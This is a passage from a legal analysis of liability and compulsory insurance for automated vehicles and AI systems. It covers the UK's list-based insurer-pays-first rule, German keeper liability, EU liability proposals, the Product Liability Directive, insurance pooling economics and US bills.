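Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with this problem by making the insurer pay first. Its first part came into force on 21 April 2021. Section 1 defines an "automated vehicle" as one on a list that the transport secretary must publish and keep up to date. The list covers motor vehicles that, in the minister's opinion, are designed or adapted to be capable of driving themselves safely in at least some circumstances, and that can lawfully be used that way on British roads. It can identify vehicles by type, by their registration documents or in some other way.

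Under section 2, the insurer is liable when a listed, insured vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself" on a road or in another public place. The injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless. Unusually for motor insurance, the insurer must also compensate the insured person, so somebody in the driver's seat can claim on the car's own policy. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property, but not damage to the car or to goods it carries for payment. The limit on property claims is the same as under ordinary compulsory motor insurance.

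If a car veers off a British road and injures both a cyclist and the person in the driver's seat, their claims for compensation depend on the car's legal status and on what the driver was doing.

| What happened | Who pays the cyclist | Who pays the person in the driver's seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver assistance was on and the driver was reading a phone | The driver's motor insurer | Nobody, unless the car was also defective |
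| Driver assistance failed and a careful driver could not react in time | The manufacturer, if the cyclist proves a defect | The manufacturer, on the same condition |
| An unlisted car drove while its owner slept, trusting it to drive itself | The driver's motor insurer, because sleeping at the wheel is careless | Nobody, unless the car was also defective |
| A listed car was driving itself | The car's insurer, without proof of carelessness | The car's insurer |

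The cyclist can claim from an insurer in every row except the second. The list makes a bigger difference to the person in the driver's seat, who can claim from an insurer only in the last row.

After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the injured person. Under section 5, the other liable party owes the same liability to the insurer once a judgment, arbitration or agreement has fixed the amount. If the insurer pays a cyclist £200,000 and then shows that a defective sensor caused the crash, it can claim the £200,000 from the sensor's producer. If it recovers more than it paid, it must pass the difference on to the cyclist. The insurer, which can hire engineers, therefore takes on the dispute about the software in place of the injured person.

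An injured person who helped to cause the accident receives less compensation, as in any other claim. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let the car start driving itself when it was inappropriate, for example by switching on a motorway feature in a village.

Insurers can otherwise limit this liability only under section 4, which concerns software. A policy may exclude injuries to an insured person that result directly from software changes the policy prohibits, if that person made the changes or knew about them. It may also exclude that person's injuries if they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

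Suppose an owner installs a prohibited software modification, then lends the car to her brother, who is insured to drive it but doesn't know about the change. If the modified software causes a crash that injures both of them and a pedestrian, the insurer can refuse the owner's claim. It must pay the brother, because the exclusion applies to him only if he knew that the policy prohibited the change. It must also pay the pedestrian, though it can recover that money from the owner if the policy allows. The Act therefore treats an exclusion as a matter between the insurer and the person who broke the terms, as British law already does for an unroadworthy car.

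### What the list settles, and what it leaves open

An insurer can check whether a car is on an official list before setting a premium, and a crash victim can check after the crash. If a statute instead defined an automated vehicle as one that can safely drive itself, a defendant could argue that the crash proved the car did not meet the definition. If a listed car turns out to be dangerous, it is still on the list, so its victims keep their rights against the insurer.

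The rules for listed cars do not apply to a car that can drive itself but is missing from the list. A visitor might bring over a car with a Level 3 feature that is legal in Germany, switch it on in Kent and look away from the road. If the minister has not listed that car, the visitor is legally an ordinary driver who was not paying attention. After a crash, other people would probably still receive compensation, but the visitor would not.

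The second half of the trigger is still a description. Under section 8, a vehicle is "driving itself" if it is in a mode in which no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. An insurer could accept that a car was on the list but argue that it needed monitoring in thick fog, and so was not driving itself. A court might reply that the test concerns the mode, whatever the weather, but the wording does not settle the dispute.

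Section 2 also leaves a gap when a private owner has let the insurance lapse. It makes the insurer liable if the car is insured, and otherwise makes the owner liable only where the owner is the Crown or a public body that the law exempts from insuring. The Motor Insurers' Bureau may not help, because it ordinarily pays a debt that somebody owes. If the car was driving itself and nobody was careless, it is unclear who owes that debt. A court might hold the owner responsible for putting an uninsured car on the road, but the Act contains no such rule.

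The words "road or other public place" carry over the old British limit, which Parliament defended after the Vnuk ruling. Section 2 therefore does not cover an accident in which a listed car, parking itself in a fenced company yard, crushes a worker against a wall.

### Which cars the Act applies to in late 2026

For several years the list had no practical effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had still not published one, and attributed this largely to the lack of automated vehicles on British roads. A description of capability would also have applied to very few cars, so the delay does not show that a list is a bad trigger. The hands-free systems that some British drivers already use on motorways still require them to watch the road.

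The government's pilot scheme for vehicles with no safety driver uses the list. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a successful applicant receives a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The government then lists the vehicle under the 2018 Act. A service that carries passengers is also expected to have a permit, which needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority or, for some bus services, the body that controls bus franchises. The operator must show an insurance document that covers at least third-party liability and the insurer's liability under section 2.

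A passenger or pedestrian injured by a car in one of these driverless pilots can therefore claim directly from the insurer if the car was driving itself and caused the accident. The guidance goes further than the statute and calls for enough insurance to cover all liabilities arising from the vehicle and its operations. This matters for harm outside section 2, such as an injury to a passenger who trips over a badly placed ramp while the car is parked.

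But the robotaxis that Londoners can hail are not in that scheme. On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in cars that use Wayve's driving software. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London (TfL) licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. TfL's approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).

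The 2018 Act does not help people injured by these cars. The cars are not licensed as automated vehicles, and because the driver must monitor them, they are not "driving themselves" even when the software does all the steering. An injured person must rely on ordinary motor insurance and show that the driver or one of the companies was at fault, or that the car was defective. An injured passenger would have a stronger claim if the same software were running in a car with an empty driver's seat.

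Trials without passengers are in the same position. Connick (2026) explains in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the government's automated vehicle unit, that they must always have suitable insurance and a competent, licensed person ready to take control. If a company doesn't follow the government's code of practice for trials, that can count against it in court, which may help a victim prove carelessness. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's American robotaxi company, began autonomous driving in London in April with trained specialists behind the wheel.

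By the autumn of 2026, the British insurer-pays-first rule had little or nothing to apply to. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) said in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe, although companies hoped to start in London before the end of the year. The first service to launch there will be the first real test of section 2.

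### From a list to an authorisation

The government intends to replace the list in the second half of 2027 with a system of authorisation under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. No vehicle can be authorised until those provisions take effect, so there are no authorised vehicles in late 2026. The Act sets a "self-driving test" that a vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a feature, and if it can do so "safely and legally" with that feature. The test depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle is meant to travel, so a car may pass it for motorways and fail it for towns.

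The new system still depends on an official decision, but it is more precise than the list. Authorisation attaches to particular features and conditions of use, and the Act defines monitoring more clearly. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. Ten taxis can therefore still be travelling autonomously while a control-room employee watches them to see whether a passenger has fallen ill. Under the 2018 wording, a lawyer could at least have argued otherwise.

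The authorisation also names an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives and must ensure it continues to meet the test. A car with nobody able to take the wheel also needs a licensed operator to handle matters such as maintenance and breakdowns. If someone could take over, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge" and generally protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

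Ministers will judge safety against published principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the draft principles, on which consultation closed on 9 September, would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This standard governs whether a car is allowed on British roads and does not affect an injured person's claim. The insurer still pays if the automated vehicle caused a crash that a careful human driver would also have had.

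The list will also soon determine what companies may call their cars. From 7 January 2027, marketing aimed at British users may describe a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" only if the vehicle is listed or authorised. A separate offence covers other wording likely to make people think an unlisted car can safely drive itself. Makers may still use "autonomous" for a single feature such as emergency braking, as long as the wording does not suggest the whole car drives itself. According to Salisbury's *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (2026), Tesla has already renamed its Full Self-Driving product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

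These rules matter for insurance because drivers who mistake driver assistance for automated driving are the people most exposed by the gap between the two. If they stop watching the road because they believe the car is responsible, they risk injuries that no insurer will have to compensate.

### A crash during the handover

A car with a user-in-charge will sometimes have to return control to a person by issuing what the Act calls a transition demand. The user then has a set period to respond. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, the user's protection from prosecution ends when this period does, whether or not the user has taken the wheel.

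Suppose a listed car on a motorway approaches roadworks and gives its user ten seconds to take over. If it hits a van after four seconds, it was driving itself, and the insurer pays both the van driver and the user. If the user takes the wheel after seven seconds and swerves into the van a second later, a human was in control at impact, but the car may have contributed by warning too late. The insurer may still be directly liable, because the 2018 Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly caused and treats two or more causally related accidents as one.

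The third version is the most difficult. The user ignores the demand, the ten seconds run out, and the car hits the van at fourteen seconds while slowing to a stop in its lane. Under the criminal rules, the user is now responsible as a driver. The insurance claim depends on whether the car was still in a mode that needed no monitoring. The user would argue that the car was steering itself, and the insurer would reply that the car needed a human driver because it had asked for one. Even if the user won that point, the Act would allow a court to reduce the damages for the user's carelessness. A court that valued the injuries at £100,000 and held the user 40% responsible would award £60,000.

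The van driver has much less at stake in this argument. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* notes that the policy on a car with a user-in-charge must cover both human and automated driving. The same insurer therefore pays whether the user was careless or the car was driving itself. This protects third parties better than any improvement to the definition of "driving itself" could, because they can claim from that insurer in either case. The insurer still needs to know whether the car was driving itself, both to settle the user's own claim and to determine whether it can recover money from the manufacturer.

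That answer will depend on data from the car showing whether the system was on, whether it issued a transition demand and what happened next. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, recommended that whoever controls this data should have a legal duty to give insurers what they need to decide a claim. They also proposed keeping the data for 39 months, which covers the three-year time limit for injury claims plus three months to deal with a claim that arrives on the last day. According to Hogan Lovells, the government accepted the duty of disclosure in principle but had not decided how to introduce it. Without that duty, insurers may have to rely on consent clauses in their policies, which do not bind a manufacturer that never signed them.

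Insurers' comments focus on these problems of proof and recovery. Marco Distefano, managing director of AXA Retail, told Insurance Times in 2025 that liability would fall on the driver, or on the manufacturer or software provider, depending on who was in control, and that vehicle data would be crucial to establishing this. His description fits the question of who finally bears the loss better than it fits the victim's claim, which goes to the insurer first. He added that insurers could not fully work out how to price the risk until detailed legislation was in place. The Association of British Insurers also called data sharing vital.

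The mood had not changed much a year later. *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact thinks motor insurers are not yet ready for the complicated liability and recovery questions. Wyard (2026), Allianz UK's director of technical underwriting, expects automated vehicles to reshape liability, data and policy design, in *Allianz’s Wyard on motor insurance shifting from drivers to tech risk*. There is some disagreement over how much data to demand. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, Allchorne (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advises insurers to avoid asking for more than a core set of data where they can. The core set should be enough to show whether the system was engaged, but proving a software defect against a manufacturer may take much more.

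### Cars that somebody drives from elsewhere

A remotely driven car has nobody in the driver's seat, but a person drives it from a control station over a mobile network. The German company Vay began a service in Las Vegas in 2024 in which remote drivers deliver rental cars to customers. Such a car can look exactly like a robotaxi to a pedestrian, but it does not meet Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle, because a person drives it. It is also not "driving itself" under the British Act, because an individual is controlling it.

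Ordinary motor insurance should cover injuries caused by a careless remote driver. But if a network failure freezes the picture for two seconds, the remote driver may have done nothing wrong, so the injured person has to look for fault in the operating company, the equipment or the network. A sudden failure of driver assistance creates the same gap, and here the legislature has not required an insurer to pay first. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended that victims of remote driving receive compensation without proving fault, and that remote drivers not be liable for failures beyond their control.

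Britain's pilot scheme avoids the problem by limiting remote staff to advice. If a taxi stops behind a broken-down lorry, an employee may suggest a route around it, but the car must plan and carry out the manoeuvre itself. If it then clips a cyclist, section 2 applies because the car was driving itself. If an employee steered the car with a joystick, section 2 would not apply for those few seconds, and nobody at the scene might know. The scheme's wider insurance requirement should then cover a careless employee, but the cyclist would have to prove the carelessness.

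### Germany's different starting point

German law relies less on its definitions, because a car's keeper is strictly liable to other people whether a human or a computer was driving. The pedestrian in the hard cases above, hit by a car with a faulty driver assistance system or by a remotely driven car whose screen froze, can normally claim from the keeper's insurer without proving carelessness.

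Germany defines automated driving by a list of technical abilities that it added to its Road Traffic Act in 2017. The system must be able to do the driving, follow traffic rules, let the driver override it and recognise when the driver has to take over. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets these conditions. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the car asks or when something is obviously wrong.

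The definition affects how much a victim can receive under strict liability. The limit for death and injury in one accident is €5 million for an ordinary car and €10 million when the accident results from the use of an automated or autonomous driving function. To recover more, the victim must prove fault. The same injuries to a family could therefore exceed the limit if the car was using driver assistance but not if it was driving at Level 3.

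Strict liability also generally doesn't protect people who were operating the vehicle. A German driver injured while the car was driving itself may have to claim against the manufacturer, whereas a user in a listed British car could claim from the car's insurer. The people left exposed in Germany are mostly drivers, while in Britain they are mostly people injured by cars that fall just outside the list.

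A 2021 reform allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, overseen by a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. The keeper's insurance must also cover that supervisor. Remote driving has had separate rules since 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial regulation. It treats the person at the control station as the driver. The keeper remains strictly liable, so if the connection is lost, the victim does not have to prove who was at fault.

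## Tying liability and compulsory insurance to a definition of AI

German law can make a car's keeper strictly liable and require insurance because anyone can recognise a car and a register shows who keeps it. EU institutions have considered doing the same for AI systems, which have no familiar shape or number plate. A vague definition of AI does limited damage if it determines only who must keep technical records, but much more if it determines whether an injured person has to prove carelessness or whether the person who caused the injury had to be insured.

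### Parliament's list of high-risk systems

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is the fullest version of this idea. It is a resolution with a draft regulation attached, and Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would have been strictly liable for death, injury and property damage, and for serious non-physical harm that led to an economic loss. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they took care or that the system acted autonomously. Their only general defence would have been force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control.

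The draft recognised two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the system's risks and also benefits from its use, like a restaurant with a robot waiter. A backend operator continuously shapes the system's features and supplies data and support, like a company that runs the robot's software remotely. Both would have needed liability insurance, unless an existing policy already gave enough cover, and a victim could have claimed the full compensation from either.

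The draft's loose definition of an "AI-system" covered software that "displays behaviour simulating intelligence" and acts with some autonomy towards a goal. The resolution acknowledged that AI includes "simple statistics", and suggested that "automated decision-making" might be a less ambiguous term. The loose wording had little effect on the duty to insure, which depended on an annex that was to list every high-risk system and the sectors where people used it. The Commission was to review the annex at least every six months. An early draft by the German member Axel Voss had listed drones, highly automated vehicles and some robots, but Parliament left the annex blank.

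Parliament's 2020 guidance on which AI systems to list as high-risk gave that term a different meaning from the one it now has in EU law under the AI Act. A system was high-risk if it could cause significant harm "in a manner that is random" and beyond what people can reasonably expect. The preamble contrasted people in a public square, who cannot know that a machine endangers them, with a patient who has agreed to surgery. This resembles the reasoning behind compulsory motor insurance. A credit scorecard, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, fits Parliament's test badly because the lender knows exactly whom the system may harm.

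The list in the annex could have left new systems without compulsory insurance for a time. Parliament wanted the Commission to assess a system's risk alongside its product safety checks, so that the system would be classified before it reached the market. But changes to the annex were to take effect six months after adoption. If the Commission missed a dangerous system at launch and added it at the next six-monthly review, operators could have used it for about a year without compulsory insurance.

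Parliament also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm, with any later listing backdated to the first such incident. The articles of the draft regulation don't contain this rule. Under it, operators would have owed compensation for accidents they had no duty to insure against at the time. The preamble suggested that member states could set up special funds for victims of systems not yet on the list, while the resolution rejected a publicly funded scheme for the whole EU. For other unlisted systems, the operator was liable only for fault but had to prove that it was not at fault.

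### What the caps would have done

The draft limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and economic loss. People harmed by the same operation of a system had to share these amounts. If a listed cleaning robot in a railway station knocked over a heavy display and injured four people, each with losses of €1 million, each would receive €500,000. If a car had caused the same injuries, the EU minimum for motor insurance, €6.45 million per accident, would have covered all four in full.

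The preamble justified the low ceiling by stating that the regulation dealt only with harm to a single person from a single operation. However, the article on caps covered cases where several people were hurt at once, which is when the ceiling is most likely to matter. The result is also hard to reconcile with Parliament's stated aim that people harmed by AI should have the same protection as anyone else.

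Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, objects that a €2 million cap may be too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a driverless car accident with several victims. The second objection is stronger, because a high cap on liability doesn't increase what is owed for minor harm. Someone who causes €300 of damage owes €300. But the draft also required insurance adequate to the caps, so operators of trivial devices on the list would have had to buy cover they could never use.

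### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) took a lighter approach, leaving national fault rules in place and making some claims easier to prove. It used the AI Act's definitions of "AI system" and "high-risk AI system", so anything outside Article 3(1) of that Act would also have been outside the directive.

In a fault claim involving AI, the claimant must show that the defendant did something wrong, that this affected the system's output, and that the output caused the harm. The draft eased this burden in two ways. For high-risk systems, a court could order a provider or user to disclose evidence to someone with a plausible claim, and could presume that a defendant who disobeyed had broken the relevant duty. For AI systems generally, a court could presume that the fault affected the output if the claimant established the fault, showed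 that it probably influenced the output, and proved that the output caused the harm. The defendant could try to rebut this presumption.

A borrower with a new job applies to one of the two lenders with identical scorecards. She has missed one payment, but the lender's records wrongly show two, which puts her default risk over its limit, and it turns her down. At the first lender, whose weights came from old loans, she could have asked a court to order disclosure. If she showed that the lender had broken a legal duty to keep her data accurate, the court might have presumed that the breach affected her score. She would still have had to prove that the score caused the refusal and that the refusal cost her money. At the second lender, she probably could not have relied on either the disclosure order or the presumption, because the committee's scorecard is probably not an AI system.

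In practice she hardly needs the presumption against either lender, since anyone with the formula and the correct data can redo the calculation. Under the draft, the presumption did not apply to a claim about a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The first lender could therefore have defeated it by handing over the scorecard.

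This exception depended on how hard a system was to understand, and that difficulty was the Commission's reason for helping claimants. The definition of AI was only a rough substitute for it. The exception partly corrected this by withdrawing help from claimants who faced a simple AI system, but it gave no help to those who faced a hard-to-understand program that didn't count as AI.

Bertolini's more basic criticism is that, before using the presumption, a claimant would have had to show that the AI system, rather than a person, had caused the accident. This is often the hardest part of the case, and where claimants most need help. Bertolini also argues that a defendant who broke an ordinary rule, such as a traffic rule, while using AI would have fallen outside the presumption, because the fault had to be a breach of an AI-specific duty. This reading seems too narrow, at least for systems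 that were not high-risk, because the Commission's explanatory memorandum said that the fault could lie in breaking other EU rules, including those on flying drones.

The borrowed term "high-risk" was also a problem because the AI Act lets a provider document its own opinion that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk. Bertolini points out that no official procedure definitively settles whether the provider is right. A French court and an Italian court could therefore have classified the same product differently, years after an insurer had priced the policy.

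The draft directive did not make insurance compulsory. In the Commission's consultation, which drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer groups and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability combined with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission postponed the question. Member states would have had two years to adopt the directive, and five years after that the Commission would have reviewed whether no-fault liability and insurance were needed. Even before that review, an insurer that had compensated a victim could have taken over the victim's claim and received the same help in proving it.

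In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In September 2024, a study by Parliament's own research service had recommended a more radical alternative, a regulation on liability for software instead of a directive about AI, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*.

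### One operator to sue

Bertolini also doubts that AI is a useful category for liability law. The AI Act's definition is broad enough to include a smart toothbrush, and the risks of diagnostic tools, trading algorithms and industrial robots have little in common. A single regime for all of them would burden harmless products and miss the specific dangers of others. Bertolini prefers separate rules for each class of application, like those that already exist for traffic and medicine. This requires more laws, but each can define its subject precisely.

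As a fallback, the study proposes using the AI Act's high-risk category with two changes. An official procedure would certify which systems belong to it, and the law would have no second, milder regime for all other AI. The study rejects a second regime because AI is spreading into most activities, so a special rule for ordinary AI would gradually replace much of general liability law. Both the 2020 text and the withdrawn directive contained such a rule.

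For systems inside the category, Bertolini wants one party to be strictly liable. The study gives the example of a man who has lost both arms and drives an adapted car using an AI-controlled bionic prosthesis. He dies when the car leaves the road. The cause could have been a driving error, a prosthesis that misread his nerve signals, bad servicing by a technician, or a service appointment he missed. Parliament proposed making all the operators jointly liable, but on Bertolini's reading of the 2020 text, an operator is liable only if the risk it controlled caused the accident, so the family would still have to find out what went wrong.

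Under Bertolini's approach, the family would claim from the business that controlled the system when providing the product or service to the victim. That business could then recover money from the manufacturer or the maintenance company, and could combine many small claims about the same fault into one lawsuit that no individual victim could afford to bring. The British rule for automated vehicles also spares the victim from investigating who was responsible, but under that rule the insurer pays first.

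That difference exposes a weakness in the proposal. Bertolini expects the operator to insure itself and recover the premiums through its prices, which a well-run company would do. But if the operator is a small clinic that has no policy and cannot pay, the family goes uncompensated even though its legal claim is strong. Under Parliament's text, the family might have been able to claim against a richer backend operator. The study accepts that joint liability could be added as further protection. Directing every claim to one business makes that business's solvency more important, which strengthens the case for requiring it to insure.

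The study ranked simply withdrawing the directive above keeping it unchanged, but below either of two stronger versions. The Commission withdrew it anyway. Bertolini predicted that national laws would then diverge, citing Germany's rules on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI.

### A product law that does not need to define AI

The EU's other main reform, the new Product Liability Directive, survived. It was adopted in 2024, must be part of national law by 9 December 2026, and applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product whether or not the software "infers" anything, so the lender's committee could not avoid it by choosing weights by hand, and it covers chess programs as well as language models. The directive addresses machine learning in its test for defectiveness, which requires a court to consider, among other things, how a product's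 ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety.

The directive can define "product" this broadly because being a product does not by itself make anyone liable. The victim must also show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can order disclosure and presume some of these facts in difficult cases. Parliament's 2020 text did not require a defect, so it had to rely far more on its list of systems to keep liability within reasonable limits.

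Faure and Li's hypothetical robot waiter illustrates the limits on what the directive compensates. If its defective software tips hot plates onto a guest, the manufacturer must compensate her for the burns and the ruined dress. The restaurant cannot claim for its carpet and plates, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Nobody can claim under the directive for damage to the robot itself. If the robot worked properly and the owner misused it, the guest will usually have to rely on national law.

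The directive doesn't help the refused borrower either, because it compensates death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss or discrimination alone. It also excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. Bertolini considers these limits serious, and adds that claims under the old directive were few because suing often cost more than the loss. Even with easier rules of proof, a claim may not be worthwhile for someone with €800 of damage.

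The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If a manufacturer is insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes to pay its victims, preferably without public money. An injured person can therefore have a valid claim under the directive, the widest of these laws, and still recover nothing.

### The insurers' objection to a mandate

Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, said in January 2025 that compulsory insurance works only in mature markets with similar risks, enough claims data, competition among willing insurers, and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves). It argued that AI as a single category meets none of these conditions because the term covers such different uses. It also pointed out that there is no register of AI operators, whereas vehicle registers identify who must hold a motor policy.

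Insurance Europe welcomed the narrowing of the AI Act's definition of AI before adoption but saw no benefit for liability insurers, because the Product Liability Directive still covered ordinary software. The definition, in Article 3(1), therefore matters less for product liability insurance, since a company's insurer has to account for faulty code whether or not a regulator would call it AI.

The federation has an interest in keeping insurers free to refuse customers, but motor insurance supports part of its argument. Britain made third-party motor insurance compulsory in 1930, after insurers had sold motor policies for about three decades. South Korea introduced its insurance rule for pavement robots while the market was still young, but those robots are much more alike than AI systems in general. A legislature can therefore give insurers some of the similarity they need by defining a narrower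 class, without waiting for the whole market to mature.

Faure and Li reach a similar conclusion, criticising the 2020 resolution for requiring operators of high-risk systems to insure without evidence that those operators might become insolvent. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, for example, because it can affect people's dignity and prospects, but an employer that wrongly rejects an applicant will seldom owe more than it can pay. The resolution also required several operators of one system to insure, which would duplicate costs. Faure and Li would attach the duty to a single activity, as motor insurance does, and let the insurer recover from anyone else responsible.

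They would also allow forms of security other than insurance, such as bank guarantees, bonds and mutual schemes. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but used its own resources to pay for enormous damage. Shipowners share the cost of oil pollution through mutual associations, and many hospitals pool malpractice risk. Members of such a pool may understand one another's risks better than an outside insurer could. Only very rich companies could do what BP did, so an authority would have to check that anyone relying on their own assets had enough.

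The argument against the insurers' caution is that it leaves some victims unpaid, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. Insurance Europe warns that compulsory insurance can make customers careless, since they know someone else will pay. Faure and Li answer that an uninsured company with few assets already has too little reason to be careful. An insurer can at least demand precautions and charge more for dangerous systems.

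Compulsory insurance for AI depends on insurers being able to tell which systems are dangerous. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025), a journal article on the recent EU legislation, finds that the new rules can make risks harder to foresee by adding legal and causal uncertainty. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it should protect through its effect on the cost of insurance. The argument is more persuasive for customers, who pay the premiums through higher prices, than for a pedestrian who buys nothing from the company whose robot hits her. For vehicles, Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, propose extending motor insurance to the new risks and object to a parallel compensation scheme. Under their proposal, legislators would not need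 to define AI for motor insurance.

### Ten thousand systems in one pool

Mistakes in the definition can affect both premiums and victims. In a hypothetical example, a law requires insurance for every "AI system", and 10,000 systems meet the definition. One hundred are hazardous, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a €1 million loss. The other 9,900 are nearly harmless, with an expected loss of €1 a year each. Insurers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they charge the same premium for every system. Excluding insurers' costs and profits, that premium is the total expected loss of €1,009,900 divided by 10,000, or about €101 a year.

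| Group | Expected loss per system | Premium per system | Total expected loss | Total premiums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hazardous systems | €10,000 | €101 | €1,000,000 | €10,099 |
| 9,900 nearly harmless systems | €1 | €101 | €9,900 | €999,801 |

The operators of the harmless systems pay about a hundred times their expected losses, while the operators of the hazardous systems pay about a hundredth of theirs. If insurance were voluntary, the harmless operators would drop out, as careful drone flyers might, until only the hazardous operators remained, each paying a €10,000 premium. Compulsory insurance keeps the harmless operators in the pool and in effect taxes them a total of about €990,000 a year to subsidise the hazardous ones.

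The flat premium also discourages precautions. If the operator of a hazardous system spent €2,000 a year to halve its risk, it would prevent €5,000 of expected loss. But the saving would be spread across the whole pool, so the operator's own premium would fall by only 50 cents. An insurer could encourage precautions by making operators bear the first part of each loss, though only up to what they can afford.

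Insurers could charge each group its own price, but they would need data to set it. The hazardous systems produce one large claim a year on average, so insurers would expect five in five years. About half the time, however, chance alone would produce three or fewer, or seven or more. Insurers would therefore need many years to learn whether the true risk was 1% or something quite different. In any single year, there is also about a one in four chance of two or more large claims, which would total at least €2 million against premiums of €1 million. This is why Insurance Europe lists data and reinsurance among its conditions.

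Pricing every policy accurately would end the subsidy between operators, but a definition that is too wide would still add administrative costs. If each policy costs €50 to sell and administer, operators of the 9,900 harmless systems would spend €495,000 a year on administration to cover €9,900 of expected losses. This is a better argument for narrowing the scope than the €101 premium, because administration uses up money that a subsidy would only move from one operator to another.

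Now suppose the definition misses 20 of the hazardous systems, perhaps because they run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Their expected losses of €200,000 a year then fall outside the compulsory insurance. If each operator has €50,000 in assets and no other policy, an average of about €190,000 a year in losses would go uncompensated. In any one year, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 systems causes a €1 million loss.

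The omission lowers the flat premium for those still in the pool from about €101 to €81, because only 80 hazardous systems remain among 9,980. The law therefore looks cheaper to everyone who pays for it, while the cost falls on a few future victims who don't yet know they will be harmed. The same imbalance helped the British campaign against wider motor insurance, because drivers could easily picture a £50 increase but hardly anybody expected to be hit by a car in a private field.

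A definition can cover harmless systems and leave out hazardous ones at the same time, and correcting one error need not correct the other. Removing 5,000 harmless systems from the scope would save €250,000 in administration but would not help the victims of the 20 hazardous systems the definition left out. Adding those 20 would cost €1,000 in administration, but they are hard to find because nobody knows in advance which systems outside the definition are hazardous.

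### American liability bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would tie product liability to a definition of AI. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. It would not require developers to carry insurance.

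The American bill's definition of an AI system is broader than the EU's. It covers software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions using machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or other computational methods, even if the software never changes. Both lenders' scorecards would probably qualify. As under the European directive, claimants must prove a defect or some other failing by the developer, which limits the effect of the broad definition. But the bill also counts financial injury as harm, so a borrower refused because of a defective scorecard might have a claim in America that she would not have under the European directive. The broad definition therefore matters more in America, because it brings in large numbers of purely financial disputes.

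Ordinary software that falls outside the bill's definition of AI would still be governed by state law, where courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Someone injured by a faulty program might therefore want to argue that it was AI, and its maker might dispute that. The European directive avoids this argument by including all software.

Classifying a product as AI can also bar claims against its developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from many civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products for clients, provided that the developers publish technical information about the products. A broad reading of "artificial intelligence" would help the developer under that bill, just as it would help an insurer relying on an exclusion, while an injured patient would want the court to find that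 the product was ordinary software.

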